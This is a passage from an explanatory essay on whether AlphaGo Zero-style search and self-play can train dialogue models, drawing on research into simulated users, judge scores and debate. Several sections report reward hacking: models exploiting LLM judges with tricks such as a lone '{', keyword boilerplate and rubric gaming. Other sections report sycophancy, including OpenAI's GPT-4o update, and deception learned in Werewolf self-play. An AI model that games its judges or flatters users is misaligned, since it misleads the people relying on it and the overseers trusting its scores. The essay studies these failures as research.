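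A real pupil may follow the explanation and then go back to the old method. Suppose 40% of pupils solve the new sum after the explanation alone. If the tutor asks the question first, 70% notice that their total is smaller than one of the numbers they added, and 80% of those solve the new sum. Of the other 30%, 40% solve it. The chance of success is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68.

| Tutor's plan | Copy: success | Copy: value | Real pupil: success | Real pupil: value |
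|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Ask, then explain | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

A search that uses the copy selects explaining, which has an estimated value of 0.90 but an actual value of 0.35. More simulations would only make the estimate more precise. Averaging often cancels errors in Go, but here every simulation contains the same error. If the tutor also trained on its search results, as AlphaGo Zero did, it would learn to stop asking the question.

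### The number of possible sentences

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They choose each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, compared with at most 362 moves in Go. With a vocabulary of 50,000, AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations could try about 3% of the options for the first token, and there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible messages of 20 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish that a language model can rule out. Single tokens are still awkward units to search over, because starting a reply with "Well" or "So" hardly matters and a real change of approach may take a whole sentence to show.

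DeepSeek tried tree search while developing its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company divided answers into smaller parts and used Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a value model, to search for good answers. DeepSeek then trained both the language model and the value model on the results and repeated the process, much as AlphaGo Zero did.

The researchers report two obstacles. First, the search space is exponentially larger than in chess. They limited how far the search could extend each node, but *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes in its account of the project that this limit could leave the model stuck in a local optimum, an answer better than its near neighbours but not the best available. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, and it was difficult to train one that could assess unfinished answers finely enough. The researchers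 concluded that search can improve answers when a good value model already exists, but that repeatedly improving a model through its own search remains a significant challenge.

This was one attempt, early in one project. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built MCTS into reinforcement learning for problems with checkable answers. It searches over blocks of 256 tokens, so an answer of 16,384 tokens takes at most 64 steps. The researchers tried blocks of 128 to 1,024 tokens and found that longer blocks made the tree narrower and the search less likely to find a correct solution. A suitable unit can therefore make the number of choices manageable, but neither project had to predict another person's reply.

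### Planning with a few conversational acts

Dialogue planners reduce the choices further by searching over types of message. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) introduced an early example, GDP-Zero, designed to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. It chooses among seven acts, such as making a logical appeal or proposing a donation, so there are only 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible sequences over three turns.

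A single language model, ChatGPT, suggests likely acts, writes the persuader's messages and plays the person being persuaded. To evaluate a simulated conversation, the program adds a question asking whether the person would like to donate, samples ten replies and scores each from −1 for a refusal to 1 for a donation. The value at the end of the search therefore comes from the same simulated person who gave the replies during it.

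An ordinary tree search stores one next state for each move. If GDP-Zero did this, a single unusual reply would affect everything the search explored after it. Its tree therefore records only the sequence of acts, and the program generates up to three versions of the conversation for each sequence. This protects the search from an occasional odd reply, but not from a simulated person who consistently differs from real people.

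When Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT which reply was more persuasive, it preferred the planned reply to an unplanned one in 51% of comparisons after ten simulations and 59% after fifty. Fifty simulations took 740 seconds. The researchers used ten in a test with crowdworkers, which took about 35 seconds per reply. The 40 people who talked to GDP-Zero, the planning system, found it more convincing than the 35 who talked to plain ChatGPT found ChatGPT (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5) and less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). GDP-Zero's users put their probability of donating at 0.79, compared with 0.73 for ChatGPT's users, but the difference was not significant. Even a search with an imperfect simulated person seems to have had some benefit.

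The delay has been easier to reduce than the error in predicting replies. In *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) represent a conversation as a list of numbers that captures its meaning. They train a small model on recorded conversations to predict how these numbers change after each exchange, so the search can run without generating text. This makes planning about 70 times faster, but the accuracy of the predictions is limited by how closely the recorded speakers resemble the person now talking. *Simulating Before Planning* (2025) addresses this mismatch by modeling the particular user before choosing a dialogue act.

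Results from tutoring suggest how large the mismatch can be. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces GDP-Zero's tree with repeated simulations of whole conversations, each time making the acts in the best conversation so far more likely. One language model plays both sides. In a task with five acts, where a tutor helps a pupil translate a sentence, the planner was tested only on simulated pupils and succeeded with all of them in an average of 1.03 turns. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters needed 1.08 turns, while the much stronger GPT-4o-mini needed 1.76. The smaller model is unlikely to be the better teacher, so the figures probably reflect how easily each simulated pupil succeeds.

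*Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) comes closer to AlphaGo Zero's full loop because its search results become training data. At each turn, the model writes several candidate replies. The program continues the conversation from each reply for a few steps with a simulated user, and an evaluator scores the continuations. The model is then trained to prefer the replies that lead to higher scores. If the simulated user resembles the copy in the fractions example, the model will learn to prefer the wrong reply.

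### Adding a learned model of the person

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a project from the University of California, Berkeley, shows what search needs when the rules are known but the partner is not. The researchers trained an assistant to help someone build a house in a game based on Minecraft. Only the person knows what the house should look like. Both receive 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong one. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals.

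The researchers started from AlphaZero and gave its network two more outputs, one predicting the person's next action and one predicting the reward. The search uses these predictions where AlphaZero would use the rules. During training, a model that imitates human players played the person's role. On new houses, this human model working alone completed 70.8% of the house with 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair completed 79.8%, and the human model used 158 actions. With the best assistant trained by a standard reinforcement learning method without search, the pair completed 74.1%, and the human model used 191 actions.

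Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than without it, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. Turning off the search after training did not change the results with the human model, so in this case the search helped by providing training targets.

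This is good evidence that AlphaZero's method can work with shared interests and a hidden goal. But in this game a block always goes where the player puts it, and the program can count the correctly placed blocks. The only unknown is the person, and the researchers had recordings of people playing the same game. Laidlaw and colleagues got their most effective models of human players by combining imitation with search, using the penalty for departing from human play that had worked in Diplomacy.

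### How simulated users differ from real ones

For conversation, the usual human model is a language model told to act as a user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how realistic these simulators are on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes flights or handles orders. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

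The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Only 1% of messages from customers simulated by GPT-4o were short, compared with 29% of people's messages, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulated customers also complained less when something went wrong and gave more of their details at the start. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent asks for it. An agent that used such a customer in its search would find that questions waste a turn, as the tutor did.

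Simulated customers can make an agent look worse than it is, as well as better. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Five runs give a rough estimate, so chance explains part of these differences, but probably not all. Averaged across difficulty levels, the simulated results were off by 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

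A more capable model is not necessarily better at simulating a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to be a good assistant makes it poor at playing a user. In one of their tests, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in role only 39% of the time and otherwise started answering its own question.

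UserLM-8b is a model trained to predict what the human wrote in 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. It stayed in its role as the user 94% of the time. As an assistant on maths and coding tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The lower score may be more realistic, but the experiment cannot confirm this because no people did the tasks.

UserLM-8b did poorly on τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 for its similarity to people. UserLM-8b scored 62.0, GPT-4o 71.2 and the best simulator 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. UserLM-8b sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer-service agent. A customer in τ-bench has to follow detailed instructions, and Zhou and colleagues think the specialised models were not capable enough to follow them. Learning to imitate the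 users of a general chatbot evidently does not prepare a model to play every kind of person.

Existing tests can miss a biased user simulator. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered a simulated user so that it gave one agent more favourable feedback. The bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of four existing evaluation suites detected it.

### Whether training with simulated users helps real ones

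An unrealistic partner could still teach useful habits. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft, 2025) is the most encouraging case. It aims to make a model consider how its reply affects the rest of the conversation, using lookahead without a search tree. For each reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user for up to two more turns. The reward combines the extended conversation's success at the task with a language model's rating of how engaging it is, minus a penalty for length.

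In one coding example, the user asks for a function that splits a file into words. One reply gives a program based on several guesses, and another asks what the user wants. Neither reply gets any task score at first, because the program is wrong and the question contains no program. After two simulated turns, the question scores much higher because the user's answer leads to a correct program.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and had 201 people write a document with the trained model, CollabLLM, the original model, or the original instructed to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time. The instructions alone worked less well, and people complained that the model kept asking the same things. Some also said that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

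Suh and colleagues tested the simulator's effect more directly. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, varying only the simulated user. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to act as a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. Then 283 people wrote documents with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. The middle columns below give the language-model judges' average scores out of 100.

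| Assistant | With the role-playing user | With the fine-tuned user | People preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user added 20 points with that user but produced no measurable gain with people. It also added 12 points with a simulator not used in training, so testing with a held-out simulator can overstate the gain too. Suh and colleagues suggest testing with other simulators as a practical substitute for testing with people, and in their experiment this did rank the assistants correctly.

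Enlarging the fine-tuned user simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters produced a significantly better assistant, raising the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 67.9% to 75.0% on a benchmark of real users' requests. Using a larger role-playing model as the simulator did not significantly improve the assistant. The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing and made no significant difference in maths and coding, where the right answer usually doesn't depend on who is asking.

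CollabLLM was also trained with a role-playing model as its simulated user, yet it helped people with similar writing tasks. This may be because its reward measured progress towards a particular document and penalised length, whereas Suh and colleagues used only the judges' ratings. The starting models also differed. Suh and colleagues tried more realistic role-players too, with real opening messages or varied personalities, and the assistants trained with them scored higher on the benchmark. They tested only the simplest role-player's assistant with people, so the 50.6% result can't be generalised to all role-playing.

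Another idea is to make the simulated user harder to please. In *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the user hidden beliefs, desires and intentions, and trained it to resist the system's influence as long as the user's replies remained rational. The system had to infer this hidden state from the conversation. In charity persuasion, the trained system succeeded with 78.8% of difficult simulated users, compared with 61.6% when only the system learned. This agrees with IB-RL's finding that a learning partner can be better than a fixed one. But in emotional support, the system resolved every difficult user's problems in under two turns on average. Few people in distress would be helped that quickly, so training a simulated user to resist does not necessarily make it realistic.

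### How much long reasoning can replace

One counterargument is that language models no longer need a separate search, because a reasoning model writes out its working before it answers and so can try an approach, notice a mistake and go back. Noam Brown compared this extra computation to AlphaGo's search. DeepSeek's researchers used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers, and the model learned to reason at length without tree search. A tutor that reasons this way could consider several questions, imagine the pupil's response to each and choose one, without a list of acts or a separate value model.

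This addresses the problem of too many sentences well, but the other two less well. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's search, which produced a training target for every position, reasoning alone does not produce one for every step. DeepSeek could still train on the final result because a program could check the answer, but a tutor's reasoning may end in a confident and mistaken belief that the pupil has understood. The same model also produces both the tutor and the imagined pupil. If it predicts that a reminder will be enough, further reasoning may only add arguments for giving one.

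A reasoning model can, however, decide to ask the pupil a question, such as "Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2?", and the answer gives it information that simulation could not. But on a test of ambiguous questions, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o asked for clarification only 15% of the time. CollabLLM, which had trained on coding conversations, asked 53% of the time, but it also answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with GPT-4o's 96%.

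## When the outcome is a judge's score

Even with a perfectly realistic simulated pupil, training a tutor would still require a way to score each lesson. In Go, a program can score the final board position quickly and exactly, and the score doesn't depend on who played or what they say.

People can score conversations, but only slowly. AlphaGo Zero's first training run used the results of 4.9 million self-play games. At five minutes per conversation, a rater would need about 200 years of full-time work to score that many. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. It works quickly, but it can be unreliable on replies unlike those in its training data. Developers can also instruct a general language model to act as the judge, often with a rubric (a list of criteria that a good reply should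 meet).

All of these scores are proxy rewards, meaning measurable scores that stand in for what the trainer wants and can differ from it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a language-model judge's score as

*J* = *r* + *B* + ε

where *r* is the true reward, *B* is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as a liking for long or flattering replies, and ε is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases *B* instead of *r*.

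In cooperative self-play, both speakers benefit from a larger *B*. Suppose copies of one model play a tutor and a pupil, and both receive *J*. The pupil says "Oh, now it makes sense!" after every explanation, and the judge takes this as a sign of learning. The tutor could check by setting another sum, but a wrong answer would lower the tutor's own reward. In a zero-sum game, an error that favours one player hurts the other, who then has a reason to expose it. In the IB-RL telesales experiment, giving both sides the same proxy reward, a model-assigned score, made the sales agent worse than imitation alone.

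### Choosing the best of a hundred replies

A judge can be right on average and still overrate the replies it selects. Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 100 replies averages about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5.

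Its true quality is only about 1.8. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a high score. For other variances, the expected quality of a reply with score *s* is

*s* · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

A judge that made no errors would have found a reply with a quality of about 2.5.

With errors like these, choosing from more replies still helps, but quality improves less than the scores do. Heavy-tailed errors, where very large mistakes are much more common than in a normal distribution, can be far more damaging. Suppose, for example, that one reply in 100 contains a trick that always earns a score of 10, although the reply's true quality is 0. The table compares the winning reply with and without these tricks.

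| Replies to choose from | Normal errors: score | Normal errors: quality | With the trick: score | With the trick: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

In the last two columns, the score keeps rising while the quality rises and then falls, which is called over-optimisation. Training makes this worse than a single selection would. With 100 candidates, a reply using the trick wins 63% of the time, so a model that learns to imitate the winners will go from using the trick in 1% of its replies to using it in most of them.

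### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

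They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the two policies. When they selected the best of *n* replies, the gold reward followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α describes the initial gain and β the later damage. The gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and then falls, even as the proxy score continues to rise. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve with log *d* in place of the second *d*.

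Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher long after the extra length stops helping. Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because with such errors a higher score always means higher expected quality.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped. A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model did not improve the gold reward at a given distance and only stopped training earlier. A similar penalty had helped in Diplomacy by keeping programs close to human conventions, but penalties of this kind cannot correct a judge's mistakes. Gao and colleagues caution that their result for the penalty may depend on their settings. Their gold standard was also a model, so the experiment leaves out any gap between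 what raters prefer and what is good for them.

Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for the true reward.

More preference data helps surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory treats optimisation as choosing the best of many normally distributed draws, much as in the calculation above. It predicts that the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

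√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the trainer allows. If *K* is not the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The measured peaks fitted this formula much better than growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*. For the smallest proxy, however, growth in proportion to log *M* fitted almost equally well, so the exact form of the law is less certain than the slow growth.

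Every additional game of Go gives AlphaGo Zero a new, correct result, but additional conversations scored by the same judge give the trainer no new information about the judge's mistakes. They do give the model more chances to find those mistakes.

### Tricks that fool a language-model judge

Some language-model judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct maths answer, even when they have a reference solution to compare it with. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) investigates which of these tricks a model learns to use.

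A model has to produce a trick before training can reward it. The researchers therefore multiplied how often the model used each trick by how often the judge accepted it, and called the result the trick's exposure. In their experiments, each training step used 256 answers. A trick that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6).

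A small model was trained against seven judges in 36 main runs. In 12 of these, the model learned to exploit its judge, and the trick it exploited first was always the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those 12 runs.

All 12 runs used hard problems. As in IB-RL, an answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others in its group, which here contains eight answers to the same problem. A trick's advantage is about 2.5 if it is the only answer to earn a reward, but about 0.5 if it is one of six. Training therefore reinforces a trick most strongly when the model has few honest ways to succeed.

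A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will withstand training. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% static accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% static accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

Lyu and colleagues planted these tricks in the model's fine-tuning data, so their results do not show that models discover such tricks easily. In the control runs without planted tricks, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. A more capable model or a longer run might discover some, but this experiment did not test that.

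Output that exploits a judge can also look legitimate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated system for improving prompts whose judge gave higher scores for certain keywords. The system learned to wrap every explanation in boilerplate containing those keywords, which raised the score without adding meaning. The judge had agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

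### When the checklist is the problem

Scoring specific criteria might seem safer than asking a judge for one overall score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training models to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. The two judges were the relatively weak GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies, which took no part in training, checked the results.

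At regular intervals, the researchers identified the criteria that the trained model newly met according to its own judge. They then calculated the share of those criteria that all three outside models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

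The most common mistake was giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as mentioning one of two required facts. With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the outside models' scores had levelled off, so it could not be used to tell when to stop.

A stronger judge greatly reduced these errors, but the rubrics caused another problem. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three outside models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

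About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. A tutoring rubric could have the same weakness if it rewarded an explanation, an example and some encouragement but didn't penalise a tutor for talking too much for the pupil to think.

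Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and the outside models may share some biases with the training judges. But the same models reversed their preference when the rubric was removed, so misapplying the rubric cannot be the main explanation.

### Flattery and user approval

Asking the people in the conversation for their opinion may not solve this. They may prefer a reply because it pleases them, even if it does them no good. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When tested on posts from an online forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

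The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies as better and trusted it more. Training with these ratings as the reward would favour the model that gave worse help.

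OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

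Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it within days. The evaluation had much the same weakness as the reward, because both depended partly on whether users liked the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

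It is less clear how much flattery comes from human preferences in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites several studies in which some kinds of flattery increased after training on human preferences. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found that the preferred replies were only somewhat more validating. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. Both findings can be true because optimisation can turn a small bias into a large one. They also suggest that not every approving reply is flattery, so a reward that simply penalised agreement would penalise some appropriate replies too.

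### One model in every role

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied self-play directly to social conversation. In its method, OMAR, one language model plays every participant. Each copy receives its own role and the conversation so far. As a simplification, all participants speak at the same time, and everyone sees the new messages before the next turn.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 3,200 scenarios from SOTOPIA, a collection of role-playing tasks in which two characters each have a background, a goal and a secret. In one scenario, a seller wants $2.00 a pound for apples and a buyer wants to pay $1.50. The model first learned from example conversations and then began self-play, with up to five turns per participant.

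At the end of each conversation, GPT-5 scored both participants on seven criteria, including whether they had achieved their goals, how believable they were and what happened to their relationship. Each participant's combined score was the reward for the copy playing that role. The characters' goals often conflict, so average scores in self-play might not rise even if the model improved. The researchers therefore tested the trained model in 100 conversations with the original Qwen model. They also tested a version of Qwen that an earlier project, SOTOPIA-RL, had trained using scores for individual messages.

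OMAR's model scored moderately but consistently higher than both baselines on the criteria used in training. Its lead was larger on five new criteria, including empathy, persuasion and willingness to compromise. In one conversation, a character who wanted fried chicken proposed having it that night and promised to go to a salad bar with the other person the next day.

This is evidence that self-play changed the model's behaviour with a partner other than its own copy, but weaker evidence that the model became better to talk to. GPT-5 supplied the training rewards, and GPT-5-Chat, a model from the same family, judged the test. If both overvalue warm or conciliatory wording, self-play will teach the model to use it, and the judge will score it as social skill. The five new criteria do not rule this out, because the same judge applied them and several reward similar language. The salad promise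 may have earned a higher score, but the conversation ended before anyone could check whether the character kept it. Ratings from people who had talked to the model, or from a different kind of judge, would have been more convincing.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a smaller model on Werewolf, a game with a definite result. The werewolves hide their identities, while the villagers try to find them and vote them out. Winners received a reward of 1 and losers 0, with a reduction for players eliminated early. With the trained model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. This is better evidence of improvement than the SOTOPIA scores, because the rules determined who won. However, the win rate measures skill at the game, and much of a werewolf's skill is deception.

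Both experiments needed safeguards against reward hacking. Without them, training easily failed, with models repeating the game's instructions, mixing languages or writing badly formatted messages. This happened in Werewolf even though the game has an exact result. One team wins however badly everyone talks, so meaningless messages from the winning side still earn a reward.

### Credit for a bad turn

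A single score at the end also makes it hard to tell which parts of a conversation helped. Jiang and colleagues found that a poor turn could receive a high advantage if the conversation later ended well. In the first AlphaGo, these errors could cancel out over more than a million games, and search gave AlphaGo Zero a training target for every move. OMAR had neither search nor a comparable number of games.

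OMAR assigns credit for the final score in two steps. It first estimates an advantage for each turn, using a value network that predicts the final score from the conversation so far. It then uses each turn's advantage as a reward at the end of that turn and estimates how much each token contributed to it. Applying the standard method directly to every token in a long conversation gave unstable estimates.

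A simplified example shows why a bad turn can still get credit. Suppose the predicted score is 5 at the start. A rude remark lowers it to 3, an apology on the speaker's next turn raises it to 6, and the conversation ends with a score of 7. The three changes are −2, 3 and 1. The standard method adds later changes to each turn's own change but gives them less weight the further away they are. With a factor of 0.9 per turn, the advantage of the rude remark is

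−2 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.51

Training would therefore make the remark more likely. Counting only the immediate change would give −2, but it would also give no credit to a difficult question that helps later. It also requires accurate predictions after each turn, which in a conversation the value network has to learn from the judge's scores.

Jiang and colleagues added a filter in which GPT-5 checked every message. A message had to sound natural, show some reasoning, follow the required format and avoid faults such as repetition. If it failed, they set that turn's reward to zero. They also stopped training when too many messages failed or when the model's choices became increasingly random. The filter removes obvious nonsense, but a fluent but rude remark could pass it. It also adds another judgement that the model can learn to exploit.

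### Models that mark their own work

GPT-5 was at least a different model from the one in training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had the model judge itself. It wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them, and was then trained to prefer the highest-scoring ones. The improved model then repeated the process. Its answers also improved with each round on a benchmark judged by GPT-4, so the improvement was not limited to its own scores.

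This can work because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. A model that writes one good explanation in ten attempts can learn to write good ones more often if it can identify the good one. But a model that adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5 may also mark that answer as correct. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites evidence that language models struggle to judge answers without a reference answer when they cannot answer the question themselves.

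Adding more copies of a judge helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five judges is wrong on 20% of questions. Their majority vote is wrong on about 6% if their errors are independent, but still on 20% if they are copies that all make the same errors. Later methods have used a model's agreement with itself as a reward, for example in reasoning problems. In its experiments, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* found that training did not improve a student model beyond what it could already achieve by voting among its own answers. It also found that combining judges into a jury preserved the doubts they shared.

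A thousand rounds in which a model approves its own work are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand wins at Go. A model's mistaken beliefs also determine the result when it grades its own lesson, whereas the final count determined the winner when AlphaGo Zero played its copy, even if both networks had been wrong about who was ahead.

### A proof checker as the scorer

In mathematics, an exact check can replace the judge's score. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. Confident wording and the identity of the model that wrote the proof don't affect the result, so AlphaProof's proofs can be scored as exactly as AlphaGo's games were. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest.

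AlphaProof also shows that learning from an exact scorer can produce strong results without an opponent. But the checker only confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. For the Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean, and deciding whether a translation has the same meaning as the original problem still takes judgement.

Some parts of a conversation can also be scored exactly. A program can add up the value of the items in a negotiation or check whether a pupil solves a new sum unaided, although in self-play the pupil is simulated. Kindness, clarity and good advice have no comparable test.

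### Success without an exact scorer

Noam Brown thinks researchers make too much of this difference. In his Latent Space interview, he pointed to Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports. There is no simple metric for which report is best, yet he said the system does extremely well. He called it an "existence proof" that models can succeed at tasks whose rewards are hard to verify, and thought this could extend to tasks where success is partly subjective.

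The example is good evidence that training does not need a perfect scorer. The selection calculation also supports Brown, since choosing the best of 100 replies raised true quality from 0 to 1.8 even when half the variation in scores was error. A model can improve a great deal by training on a noisy judge's scores before over-optimisation sets in.

Deep Research is a weaker argument for self-play in conversation. Brown did not present it as a product of self-play, and part of his evidence was that people use it and like it, which was also true of the flattering GPT-4o. One interviewer asked whether people might struggle to distinguish a great report from one that merely looked good. Brown's impression was that they could tell good reports from bad and even mediocre ones, but he accepted that improving a score would matter little if they couldn't.

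That condition is easier to meet for a report, where a reader can find a false claim by checking the sources, than for advice about a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to the model that left them less willing to reconcile.

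## Turning dialogue into a contest

When a tutor and a pupil share a judge's score, neither has any reason to point out the judge's mistakes. Several groups of researchers have therefore made the speakers rivals. In principle this restores the minimax guarantee, but the guarantee only covers winning. Whether the winner is useful to the person who later talks to it depends on what the players competed over.

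### Why an honest debater might win

The best-known contest of this kind is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two copies of a model answer the same question, then take turns making statements, and a human judge decides who won. Each copy learns to maximise its probability of winning. After training, a user can take the model's answer without holding a debate. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Irving compared debate to self-play in games.

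The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose Anna and Ben disagree about the total of 1,024 receipts, and the judge has time to read only one of them. Anna says £50,000, but the true total is £49,000. Ben asks her for the totals of the first 512 receipts and the last 512. If her two figures add up to £50,000, at least one of them is false. Ben knows the true totals, so he picks a false one and asks her to split it the same way. After ten splits they disagree about a single receipt. The judge reads it and sees that Anna's figure is false, after checking only ten additions and one receipt.

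*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) formalizes this argument. If a suitable debate protocol exists for a class of questions, the debater with the correct answer can always expect the higher payoff, even with limited computing time. The paper uses this result to justify training on such questions through self-play.

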